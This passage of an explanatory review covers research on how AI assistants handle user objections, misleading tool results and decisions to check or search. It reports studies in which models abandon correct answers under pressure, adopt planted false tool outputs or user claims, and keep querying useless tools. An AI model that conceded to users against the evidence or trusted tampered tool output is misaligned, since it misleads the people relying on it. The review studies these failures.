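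A result may also support neither side. An irrelevant page leaves *q* unchanged, but it is a sign that the search tool may be broken. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to help, as with the agent that searched records for a missing detail.

### Agents that keep searching

Agents often keep using a tool after recognising that its results are useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) had seven agents answer questions that required combining two facts, using a search tool and at most eight actions. They made the tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from other questions. Sometimes the tool failed throughout, sometimes it recovered after one to three failures, and sometimes it began to fail later, so neither quitting at the first failure nor always persisting was best. To find out how an agent judged a result without influencing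 the agent, they asked it in a copy of the conversation.

The agents judged the failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

Giving the agents more information changed when they stopped, but mostly didn't change their reasons for stopping. Small models that knew they had eight actions tended to answer on the eighth. When the limit was sixteen, they made about twice as many searches on a failing source and succeeded no more often. A stopping rule in the prompt worked only partly, and showing agents a running count of useless results didn't make the small models stop in response to it.

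Taking the decision away from the agent did work. After five consecutive results that the agent judged useless, the software running it left answering as the only option. Averaged over all failure patterns, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rose from 50% to 60%, and four open models gained between 2.6 and 6.5 points. The threshold of five suited tools that recovered after at most three failures, and a developer would have to adjust it for slower ones. The agents' persistence was partly excusable, because the basic prompt didn't mention the limit or that unanswered questions counted as failures.

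Kawada and Kellis found an even wider gap between how models judge a proposal and what they do with it. They gave twelve open models logic puzzles, each with a proposed solution that broke the rules. When asked only to check the proposals, eleven models rejected at least 90% of them. When asked to solve the puzzles with the proposals in view, all twelve adopted 93% to 100% of the proposals they had rejected. Whether an assistant says it trusts a search result is therefore a poor guide to whether it will use that result.

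### When the tool is wrong

A single wrong tool result can mislead a capable model. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 31 mathematics problems, along with calculation tools. In half the trials, they secretly tried to replace one tool result with a plausible wrong one. Without replacements or extra checks, both models answered every graded problem correctly. The table shows their accuracy after a wrong result.

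| Extra check before the final answer | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| The model has to reconsider its answer | 100% | 100% |
| The model may ask a fresh copy of itself to review a result | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| The model may verify a result by a different method | 79.3% | 84.6% |

The optional checks helped little because the models rarely used them. They called the reviewer in 7 of 54 cases and the other verifier in 19 of 55, and got 25 of those 26 right.

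Requiring the models to reconsider worked much better than rereading usually does, but the models did more than reread. In 39 of 55 cases they made a different tool call after the wrong result, and in 11 they repeated the same call and got the correct value. The problems were also easy enough to solve without tools. A tool that kept returning the same wrong value for a hard problem would be much harder to catch.

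A tool that keeps failing can leave an agent worse off than a tool that returns nothing. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) kept the agent's instructions and permitted actions the same and varied only whether the tool returned correct information, misleading information or nothing. In the table, the question-answering scores measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of the correct answer, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

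| Model and task | Correct information | No information | Misleading information | How often the tool must work to be worth using |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, questions | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic with a calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fact-checking | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 77% |
| GPT-4o, questions | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 79% |

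The last column, calculated from the other three, is the share of tasks in which the tool would have to work for the agent to break even if it misled the agent in all the others. Llama could answer almost no questions without the tool, so even a very unreliable one would help it. GPT-4o could already answer many, so it had more correct answers to lose. Kawada and Kellis use the same formula and also find that the more competent a model is, the more reliable a source needs to be.

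These scores probably overstate how much the agents believed what they read. Qwen's 11% on fact-checking is far worse than guessing, and GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its 8 steps when the results misled it. Many agents may have run out of steps, as they did in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, a paper by many of the same researchers.

Later evidence could also offset misleading results. When only the first search was misleading, Qwen scored 39.1 on the questions, well above its 22.3 with no information.

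The tool format itself may matter less than these results suggest. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of a made-up item and allowed it to abstain. A record in the conversation sometimes gave a wrong code. When the record was a tool result, the model adopted the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the experiment four days later. It never adopted a wrong code that appeared in its own earlier message.

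Bronder then put a tool result and a piece of ordinary text side by side in the user's message, and announced both in advance. The model now adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when it came from the tool and in all 60 when it came from the text. So a record did not have to be a tool result for the model to trust it. The model may have trusted the record because the prompt had presented it as something to consult. Following the record was reasonable, since the model had no way of knowing that the code was wrong. In a separate run with a reliable verification tool, the model used the tool in all 144 conversations and always answered correctly.

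Kawada and Kellis found that models adopted wrong answers more often from a tool than from a user, but this was in smaller models and on problems the models could often solve themselves.

### Trusting bad results and distrusting good ones

An assistant that trusts its tools less will reject more bad results, but usually more good ones too. In one version of Bronder's experiment, the tool result came with ten extra fields, including a label that marked it "unchecked". The model adopted wrong codes about as often as it did without them, in 15 of 24 trials instead of 14. But it adopted correct codes in only 3 of 12 trials instead of 11. The numbers are small, and the label may not be the only cause. Still, the added fields made the model adopt fewer codes without making it any better at telling correct ones from wrong ones.

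Yang and colleagues found that models instructed to verify tool results accepted fewer false results from all three tools tested, with little loss of accuracy when the tools were right.

Rejecting a bad result helps only if the assistant has something better to use. *Don't Blindly Trust It* also tested a filter that accepted a result only if repeated queries returned consistent answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the filter rejected nearly all the bad results when they were frequent, but accuracy improved only a little because the model then had to rely on its memory. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose memory was much worse, the filter did harm.

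Whether suspicion helps also depends on how often the tool is wrong. In *When Tools Lie*, requiring Claude Haiku 4.5 to reconsider cut its error rate after wrong results from 28% to zero, but led it to doubt 1 of 31 correct results, or about 3%. That doubt did no harm because the model could redo the calculation. If half of such doubts led to a wrong answer on harder problems, then in 1,000 tasks with 20 wrong tool results, reconsidering would prevent about 6 errors and cause about 16. With 100 wrong results, it would prevent about 28 and cause about 14. The break-even point is very uncertain because the 3% comes from a single case, but a developer can't choose the right amount of suspicion without estimating how often the tool is wrong.

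The assistant can also look further only when a result is surprising, without dismissing the first search. Suppose it has run a search of ratio 9 anyway on the earlier well-established fact, which had a *q* of 0.05. If the search supports the assistant, *q* falls below 0.01 and there is no reason to look further. If it supports the user, *q* rises to 0.32, which is within the range of 0.20 to 0.80 where another check of the same kind is worthwhile if a mistake loses ten minutes. If a second, independent check also supports the user, *q* rises to 0.81 and the assistant should concede. If the second check supports the assistant, *q* returns to 0.05 and the assistant should keep its original answer.

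## What to tell the user, with or without a check

The assistant should tell the user what it examined, what it found and what could still be wrong. A bare verdict, such as "You're right, sorry" or "No, the function accepts it", doesn't show whether the assistant inspected the library, searched the web or only reconsidered, and the user can't judge the verdict without knowing that.

### Four replies about one function

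The table gives a possible reply to the ordinary library user for each outcome, with the chance *q* that the user is right at that point.

| Outcome | *q* | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| The check supports the user | 0.89 | "You're right: the installed copy of the library doesn't accept that argument, so I've taken it out of the call. If the program still fails, it may be loading another copy, which I haven't looked at." |
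| The check supports the assistant | 0.09 | "I read the function's definition in the installed copy, version 2.4, and it still accepts the argument. If you were reading about a newer version, or the program gives an error, tell me and I'll find out which copy it loads." |
| The check is inconclusive | 0.47 | "I found two copies of the library on this machine, and only the older one accepts the argument. Which one your program loads depends on how you start it, so please tell me the command you use." |
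| The assistant can't check | 0.47 | "I can't see your installed copy, and my information about this library may be out of date, so you could well be right. The line below lists the arguments your copy accepts, and if this one is missing, delete it from the call." |

When the user turns out to be right, most of the reply should be about correcting the wrong answer and anything else the assistant built on it, such as other calls that use the same argument. One acknowledgement of the mistake is enough, because a longer apology adds no information about the library. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026), the instructions that the company places before each conversation in its apps, asks Claude to own its mistakes without "excessive apology".

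When the check supports the assistant, it helps to show the user the line of code that lists the argument, since they have no particular reason to take the assistant's word. It also helps to suggest how the user might have come to a different view. If they were reading about a newer version, they can then see that each claim was true of a different version.

The assistant should mention even a small remaining doubt, because the user may know more about the stakes. At a *q* of 0.09, keeping the argument is the better choice if either mistake loses ten minutes. But suppose the user is about to leave the program running overnight, and a failure would lose 200 minutes. The threshold *C*/(*H* + *C*) is then 10/210, or about 0.05, so the user should remove the argument even though the assistant is probably right. The assistant may not know about the overnight run, but if it says there is roughly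 one chance in ten that it is wrong, the user can take that into account. If it says only "the function accepts it", the user can't weigh that risk.

An assistant can easily report an inconclusive check as a confirmation. The archive assistant described earlier could have truthfully said "I found nothing to contradict my answer," even though its tool had searched only part of the text. The reply should explain why the check was inconclusive and name something that would settle the matter.

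If the assistant can't check, its reply should depend on who is objecting. To the user who is reading the installed code (*q* = 0.90), it should say something like "You can see the file and I can't, so go by what it shows." To the habitual objector (0.13), it can say that it still thinks the function accepts the argument but hasn't seen their copy. It can give the ordinary user the check to run, as in the table. If running that line is as reliable as the assistant's own inspection, it is worth doing if it takes the user less than 3.7 minutes. The assistant could also write code that tests whether the function accepts the argument before passing it, so that the call works either way.

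The assistant should not imply in any of these cases that it checked when it only thought again. Users who hear that it "double-checked" will reasonably stop looking for the mistake themselves.

### When the user objects again

Suppose the assistant has inspected the library and reported that the function accepts the argument, and the user objects again. Whether it should reopen the question depends on what the new message adds. The table starts from a *q* of 0.09 and uses the earlier checking range of 0.20 to 0.80.

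| The user's second message | Likelihood ratio | New *q* | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "that's wrong" | 1.1 | 0.10 | Hold |
| Repeats it after reading the evidence | 2 | 0.16 | Hold |
| Pastes a specific error message | 7 | 0.41 | Check again |
| Has now opened the installed code, and the argument isn't there | 80 | 0.89 | Concede |

The second row assumes that 60% of users who are right would persist after seeing the line of code, but only 30% of those who are wrong. Repetition is then slightly better evidence that the user is right, because seeing the code gives mistaken users a reason to drop the objection. A reply that contains only the verdict loses this benefit. Even when the reply includes the code, the ratio of the two rates is only 2, and it would have to be about 2.5 to bring *q* back into the checking range.

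The error message justifies a different check. Rereading the same file would turn up the same definition, so the assistant should find out which copy the program loads. In the last row, the user may repeat the first objection almost word for word, and only the user's access to the facts has changed. The assistant and the user have probably read different copies, and the assistant should say so when it concedes.

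When the user only repeats the objection, the assistant can reply briefly, since making the same case at greater length wouldn't add evidence either. It should say that its answer hasn't changed, point to the evidence it already gave, and name what would change its answer, such as an error message.

The user may stop debating whether the library accepts the argument and just tell the assistant to remove it. The assistant can comply without conceding the point, for example by replying, "I've removed the argument as you asked. The installed copy does accept it, so the program will now use the default setting." Users normally have the right to direct the assistant's work, but their instructions don't change what the library accepts. An assistant that treats an instruction as a factual correction will either argue over a harmless request or start asserting something false. When following the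 instruction could do serious harm, the assistant needs to raise its doubt while the action can still be undone.

### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules that bear on these replies, though few of them are specifically about objections.

In the Fable 5.1 prompt, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic gives the model's cutoff as the end of June 2026. If Claude can't verify a claim about later events without search, it "neither confirms nor denies" it. An assistant that followed this rule would not have told users that Maduro was still in power. Anthropic also tells Claude to point the user to web search, which users can turn on or off, and to say when it can't verify a name, figure or fact it states. But in the earlier illustration, a user who corrected the assistant about a recent event had an 87% chance of being right, so "That's probably right,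 but I can't confirm it" would be just as honest as a neutral reply and would give the user more information. Anthropic may prefer neutrality because some users will report false news to test Claude.

Anthropic's system prompt of 16 April 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, archived in *System Prompts* (2026), tells Claude that using tools is "preferred over asking the person to do the lookup themselves". It also forbids Claude to say that it lacks access to something until it has searched for a suitable tool. Both rules concern ambiguous requests and missing information, but they would suit objections too. The second would prevent the assistant from claiming that it can't check when it hasn't tried. The Fable 5.1 prompt contains neither passage, but that doesn't show that Anthropic changed its mind, since it may have dropped them because training had made them unnecessary.

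At least one earlier Claude prompt instructed the model to think carefully before accepting a user's correction, which means reconsidering the answer rather than gathering evidence.

The rule closest to the one developed here comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *Claude Code System Prompt* (2025), a copy that a third party captured and posted on a blog, gives the wording as of 9 December 2025. It says that whenever there is uncertainty, "it's best to investigate to find the truth first" instead of "instinctively confirming the user's beliefs". It also tells the agent to avoid phrases such as "You're absolutely right". The rule doesn't account for the time and effort that investigating takes, but this matters less for a programming agent than for most assistants, because it can usually check the disputed code in a few seconds.

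OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises its standard of honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Truthfulness about what the model does would cover a claim to have checked. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a passage that criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", and also the opposite fault of privately deciding what somebody "really" wants. Under that passage, the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and leave the decision to the user. The passage is about users' intentions rather than disputed facts, but it fits the case of the user who wants the argument removed, where the assistant should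 state the consequence and then do as the user asks.

None of these rules involves estimating how likely the user is to be right or weighing the time and effort a check takes against the harm of a mistake. That may be deliberate, since a short rule is easier to follow than a calculation.

A written rule also doesn't show how a model behaves. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that the company's production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. A year later the company said much the same of the new version, according to Ifeng's *OpenAI Restructures Its AI Model Guide* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Reuters. Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) describes a separate set of tests that OpenAI built to measure how well its models follow the document. Anthropic's published prompts don't apply when other companies use Claude through the API, so the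 same model may work under quite different rules there. If a developer bans a phrase such as "You're absolutely right", the most likely reason is that the model had been using it too much.

### How users react to being corrected

Users may not like an assistant that follows rules like these. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement, stay respectful, and, when challenged, keep its position unless the user gave new evidence or a valid reason. Two "sycophantic" versions were told to be agreeable to different degrees, and a baseline had no special instructions.

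A simulated user first pressed each version repeatedly towards a wrong answer. Then 200 people were randomly assigned to one of the versions. They discussed three policy questions with it, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and rated it on five-point scales.

| Version | Accuracy after repeated wrong challenges | Average respect rating compared with the objective version |
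|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 0.78 higher |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.71 higher |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.81 higher |

All four versions scored between 53% and 55% on a general knowledge test without any pressure, so the instructions changed how the model responded to challenges rather than its underlying knowledge. The objective version scored below the baseline by 0.64 points on satisfaction and 0.52 points on trust. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly better than the baseline on any of the three ratings.

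These results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The accuracy figures come from factual questions, while the ratings come from policy discussions that had no correct answer. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how often it agreed, so people may have disliked the tone rather than the disagreement. And because the simulated user was always wrong, the objective version's 81.9% may partly reflect stubbornness, which a similar instruction produced in Basta and colleagues' tests.

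In a second experiment, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with the assistant's feedback. The final emails were about equally good whichever version of the assistant people used, so agreeable feedback did no measurable harm, though the emails were short and fairly easy to write.

On a harder task, agreement was much more harmful. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to repair two faulty models, each with four planted errors. Each student worked on one model with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and on the other with a chatbot that corrected them. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one, which was not significantly different from no improvement.

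Seventeen of the 24 students described no difference in how much the two chatbots agreed with them, and their ratings of the chatbots' helpfulness and reliability did not differ significantly. One student blamed their own uninformed questions for doing worse with the agreeable chatbot. Another rejected a correct diagnosis from the corrective chatbot and rated that chatbot unreliable because they believed the diagnosis was wrong.

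The corrective chatbot did not show the drop in approval that Naveed and Fain found. It may have been gentler, since the example in Bo and colleagues' paper begins with praise for the student's idea. The students were also working on a problem with a right answer, so they may have minded correction less than people discussing their political views. With only 24 students, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The chatbots also had help that an ordinary assistant lacks, since a separate model with access to the solutions identified each student's misconceptions.

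### What this means for training on ratings

Training a model on ratings like these will tend to make it less accurate under pressure, or at best do little to make it more accurate. In the library example, if users approve of any reply that agrees with them, an assistant that always conceded would please all 85 users who objected, while one that always found the truth would please only the 40 who were right.

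Asking for the rating after the program has run would solve only part of the problem. Users will see an error and give a low rating if the assistant wrongly contradicted them, but they may never notice the missing setting if it wrongly gave in. Late ratings would therefore penalise stubbornness much more reliably than sycophancy.

A question about the outcome may be a little more informative than one about the assistant. The students in Bo and colleagues' experiment rated their own results as better with the corrective chatbot, even though they rated its helpfulness and reliability about the same.

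When a check can settle a dispute, such as one over what a library accepts, a safer approach would be for the developer to score the verdict against the facts and use people's ratings only to choose between replies that reach the same verdict. The ratings would then reward kinder or clearer corrections without rewarding the assistant for agreeing with the user.

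## Whether agents check when they should, and what improves it

In the library example, the assistant should inspect the installed code when the ordinary user objects, but not when the habitual objector does. No experiment has directly tested whether agents make this distinction, but researchers have given agents false claims, objections and incomplete evidence, along with access to a tool that could settle the matter. Separate experiments have measured whether agents use tools when the tools help. Together, the results suggest that agents are poor at telling which of their answers need checking.

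### False claims that an agent could test

*Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* (Waqas, Golthi and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven open models on 197 tasks in which an agent carries out a series of requests in simulated software. The software's final state determines whether the agent has succeeded. The researchers added to one of the user's messages a sentence falsely claiming that some operation would do what the user wanted. They counted the agent as complying if it carried out that operation before the user's next message.

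On average, agents complied with 36% of users' false claims when they were stated confidently and 28% when they were hedged. When the false claim appeared in a tool's output instead, as a note about system policy, agents complied 28% of the time. This may understate their trust in tools, because the note appeared only if the agent had already called the right tool at the right point. Without false claims, the models succeeded in 63% of tasks on average. In each model's worst condition, the success rate fell by 17 percentage points, averaged across models.

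The agents could have checked the claims against the tools' documentation, the results of earlier calls or the state of the software, but the study doesn't score whether they did. Its compliance rate is also ambiguous. Some of the suggested operations only read information, so an agent that runs one to see whether it helps counts as complying even though it has in effect tested the user's claim. A score based only on whether the run succeeded would miss some wrong operations. Among runs that succeeded both with and without the tool's false note, agents still carried out the wrong operation about 14% of the time.

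Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XYEval*, found a similar weakness in much stronger models. They took six existing benchmarks, mostly of programming and tool use, and added a plausible but wrong suggestion from the user to each task, such as a mistaken guess about which file contained a bug. The user offered the suggestion as an opinion ("I think…"), so the agent was free to ignore it. In the programming tasks, the agent could also test it by running code.

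| Model | Average relative fall in score | Largest fall | Tasks with the largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25% | 47% | Command-line work |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 37% | Customer service |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 24% | Command-line work |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13% | 27% | Customer service |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 16% | Programming |

For most of the benchmarks, the model that wrote the suggestions had seen the correct solution, so it could make them more tempting than an ordinary user's mistakes. The comparison between models is also uneven. On the command-line tasks, for example, each Gemini model received its own suggestions, while Claude and GPT received suggestions written by Gemini 3.5 Flash.

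In the customer-service tasks, the simulated user dropped the suggestion as soon as the agent objected. Scores fell further when a pedantic user demanded a detailed explanation before dropping it, so some agents evidently have trouble both finding the right answer and persuading users of it. An instruction warning the agents about misdirected requests recovered only part of the loss.

### Objections to financial answers

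In both of those studies, the user made the false claim before the agent had answered. In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the user objects after the model has answered. Eight models answered questions about companies' finances. For one set of questions, the relevant documents were in the prompt, and for the other, the models had to find them with tools. The user then said the answer was wrong and asked the model to try again, sometimes proposing a plausible wrong answer. The table shows accuracy on the questions that required tools.

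| Model | First answer | After "that's wrong" | After a wrong alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Average of all eight models | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

The user made the bare objection after every answer, right or wrong, so the objection was correct for 38% of Sonnet 4.5's answers. The paper reports only the accuracy afterwards, which doesn't separate the mistakes a model corrected from the correct answers it gave up. Sonnet 4.5 must have abandoned at least 29% of its correct answers. GPT-5.2's score didn't change, but it may have kept all its answers, or its gains and losses may have cancelled out.

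Models with access to tools still became less accurate when the user suggested a wrong alternative. Average accuracy fell by 15.5 points on the questions that required tools, compared with 12.5 points when the documents were in the prompt. The user had asked the agents to redo the task, so they could have searched again, but the paper doesn't report whether they did. They may have agreed with the user without searching, or searched and agreed anyway.

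Background information about the user had a larger effect than a direct objection for most models. In one example, a stored profile said the user had previously reported AI assistants for calculating a company's growth rate at above 18%. With such profiles in the prompt, average accuracy on the questions with supplied documents fell from 0.84 to about 0.4. Using a second model to remove biased information raised accuracy to 0.65, while labelling the profile as unreliable and the documents as reliable raised it only to 0.53.

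A filter like this could also remove information the assistant needs. One of the profiles gave the formula the user's team uses to calculate how long a company takes to pay its suppliers. The benchmark counts an answer based on that formula as wrong, but that answer may be what the user wants.

### A missing fact one call away

Bronder's *Why Didn't It Check?* measured how often a model skips an obvious check when nobody has objected. Each task showed a small table with one important value missing. The instructions said that a missing value was unknown, prohibited guessing and allowed one call to look the value up. Qwen3-32B still asserted an answer without looking it up in 33 of 512 responses, or 6%. Of the 31 prompts that produced this failure, 29 produced it in only one of two attempts, so chance played a large part.

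Gemma 4 made the tool call in all 512 responses. Since every task required the call, this doesn't show whether Gemma called the tool because a value was missing or calls a tool whenever it can.

Bronder also tested a program that could run the check for Qwen. The program worked out the correct answer for each possible value of the missing field. If those answers differed and Qwen had chosen one without checking, the program ran the check. It did so in 21 of 64 tasks, correcting all 10 wrong answers and leaving unchanged the 11 that had been right by luck.

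The program follows the principle that a check is worthwhile only if its result could change the answer. It needed 2.1 calls for each error it corrected, so a developer should use it if correcting an error is worth more than about two calls. But it works only when software can list the possible values and the answer each one implies. Bronder also didn't measure how often it would make unnecessary calls in ordinary use.

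### From a search result to a corrected answer

Even an agent that searches may not correct its mistake. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, collected wrong answers that four open models had given from memory to questions requiring several facts. They then gave each model passages containing the correct answer, with its own wrong answer elsewhere in the conversation. The table shows how much accuracy changed compared with giving the same passages without the wrong answer.

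| Model | The model had confidently stated the wrong answer | The user was "certain" of it and asked the model to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −16.1 points | −32.9 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −1.1 | −2.4 |

No search was necessary here, so Nemotron's losses came from how it used evidence it already had. When the user insisted, gpt-oss declined to answer more often than it agreed. This may be partly because it was asked to "confirm" a claim, which it could refuse to do without offering another answer.

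In a second experiment, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron searched a collection of about 100,000 documents for answers to 100 questions. Some conversations began with a hedged guess, either right or wrong.

| Agent | Guess | Correct answers | Answers that repeated the wrong guess | Average number of searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | None | 29% | – | 15.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | Wrong | 26% | 10% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | Right | 46% | – | 13.3 |
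| Nemotron | None | 13% | – | 8.4 |
| Nemotron | Wrong | 19% | 21% | 8.7 |
| Nemotron | Right | 34% | – | 8.5 |

A correct guess helped both agents, but they still answered correctly less than half the time. Guesses had little effect on how much the agents searched, although these agents would have searched anyway. Wrong guesses made Qwen3.5 include the guessed answer in its queries more often, which weakens any support the search finds.

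Pagadala and colleagues then tried to find where the agents were failing. When each search returned 20 results instead of 5, the share of pages containing the answer that the agents found rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. When the researchers put a page containing the answer at the top of the first results, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs.

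Putting the decisive passage directly into the conversation worked much better. Compared with an unhelpful passage, it raised accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron. But in 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and then gave no answer. These tests used only about 25 questions per agent, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The right remedy depends on where the agent fails. A better search engine won't help an agent that doesn't open the right page, and neither better search nor better page selection will help one that never stops searching. In a smaller study, telling models to verify their guesses didn't consistently help and mostly replaced one kind of error with another.

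### When a tool call helps

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, divide the decision to use a tool into three parts:

- **Need** is whether the model would answer poorly without the tool.
- **Utility** is how much the tool improves the answer, which can be negative.
- **Affordability** is whether the improvement justifies the cost or, if calls are limited, which questions should get them.

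A tool can't improve a perfect answer, so the need for a tool limits how useful it can be, much as the value of perfect information limits the value of any check. Utility is harder to predict than need because it also depends on what the tool returns and how the model uses it.

To measure utility, the researchers had seven models describe 500 people, things or other subjects taken from real chat logs. Each model answered without web search, with required search and with optional search. Another model scored the answers for factual accuracy. The last column shows the average score when the better of the no-search and required-search answers is used for each question. Percentages show how often the model searched.

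| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Decides for itself | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

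GPT-5.5 searched almost as often as was optimal in hindsight, but scored no better than if it had never searched, apparently because it searched on the wrong questions. Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither was deciding when to search.

The hindsight score overstates what better judgement could achieve, because it partly reflects luck. Even if search had no effect, two attempts that were each right 85% of the time and made independent errors would include at least one right answer 98% of the time. Real attempts tend to share errors, so the effect should be smaller, but luck probably explains some of GPT-5.5's gap between 0.85 and 0.94.

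Searching made GPT-OSS-120B's answer worse 32% of the time when the answer was already good, and improved it 44% of the time when it was poor or middling. Always searching still worked better for this model than letting it decide when to search, because it had far more answers that needed improvement.

*ToolGate* reports a closer balance between helpful and harmful tool calls for an agent that answers questions about images. Of 15,782 calls, 11.8% changed a wrong answer to a right one and 9.9% did the reverse. The rest had no immediate effect on whether the answer was right, though some may have helped at a later step.

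### Predicting need from inside the model

A model may contain useful information about whether it needs help, even if it doesn't act on that information. Wu and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether a model needs help from its hidden state, the numbers the model has computed after reading the question. They let the network decide when to search and compared its decisions with the model's own. They tested this only on the six open models because it requires access to the hidden states.

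On the description task, the network raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.72 to 0.76 and Mistral's from 0.70 to 0.79. Three models that already searched almost every time scored slightly lower with it. When searches were limited to 40% of questions, the network did at least as well as each of the six models' own decisions. This was partly because the comparison favored the network, which could rank all the questions first, while each model's own search calls counted in order until the limit.

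Predicting only whether a model needs help can lead to worse results. On difficult arithmetic problems, a network that predicted need made Mistral use a calculator in 43% of cases instead of 5%, and Mistral's score fell from 0.51 to 0.43. Mistral often needed help, but using the calculator didn't help. Networks trained to predict directly whether a tool would help gave only small and inconsistent improvements.

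Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found similar information in hidden states. They gave six open models tasks ranging from simple sums to questions that no model could answer without a tool because they were about invented events. By default, the models used tools too much. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

Telling models that tools were expensive also discouraged calls they needed. For Qwen3-4B, each skipped call on a hard task lowered accuracy about 2.5 times as much as one on an easy task.

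Sun and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the models' hidden states. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, it scored the first higher 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. They used the classifier to choose whether the model's reply opened with a sentence stating that the model needed a tool or one stating that it could answer directly. This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

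The classifier may have worked partly by detecting questions that look hard, such as those with huge numbers, but it still worked fairly well among tasks of the same difficulty. *ToolGate* doesn't require access to a model's hidden states and uses only the text of the conversation and a few simple facts about each proposed call. It reduced the image agent's calls from 2.7 to 1.0 per question without lowering average accuracy.

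All these methods estimate how likely the model's answer is to be wrong before anyone objects, which would be the prior of 0.1 in the library example. An assistant would still have to combine this prior with the objection's likelihood ratio to get *q*.

### Recalibrating confidence before choosing

*Calibrate-Then-Act* gives the model an estimate of how likely it is to be right and lets it reason about whether retrieving information is worthwhile. A correct answer earns 1 point if the model answers directly. If it retrieves a document first, a correct answer earns only a fraction of a point, called the discount. A wrong answer earns nothing. The model should therefore retrieve when

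discount × accuracy after retrieval ≥ accuracy of a direct answer

Qwen3-8B's stated confidence is a poor estimate of its accuracy. On questions about little-known facts, the two differed by 0.618 on average. The model answered only 23% of these questions correctly without help, so most of that error must have been overconfidence. The researchers used questions with known answers to measure how often the model was right at each level of stated confidence. Replacing its stated confidence with these rates reduced the error to 0.029.

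| Policy | Questions with retrieval | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| The model decides | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| The model decides with recalibrated confidence | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

When the model always retrieved, its accuracy more than doubled but its reward fell, because the discounts were severe (0.1 to 0.65). Recalibration improved the model's own decisions only slightly, but it made them more responsive to the discount.

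The effect was much larger in a simple game where one of three boxes contained a prize. The model could commit to a box or first open one to check it, which reduced the value of the prize. It followed the best strategy in 94% of games when it was given the probability that each box held the prize, compared with 23% when it wasn't. Much of that difference is unsurprising, because the best strategy can't be worked out without the probabilities. But the model needed to reason as well, because it followed the best strategy in only 20% of games when researchers gave it the probabilities and turned its reasoning off.

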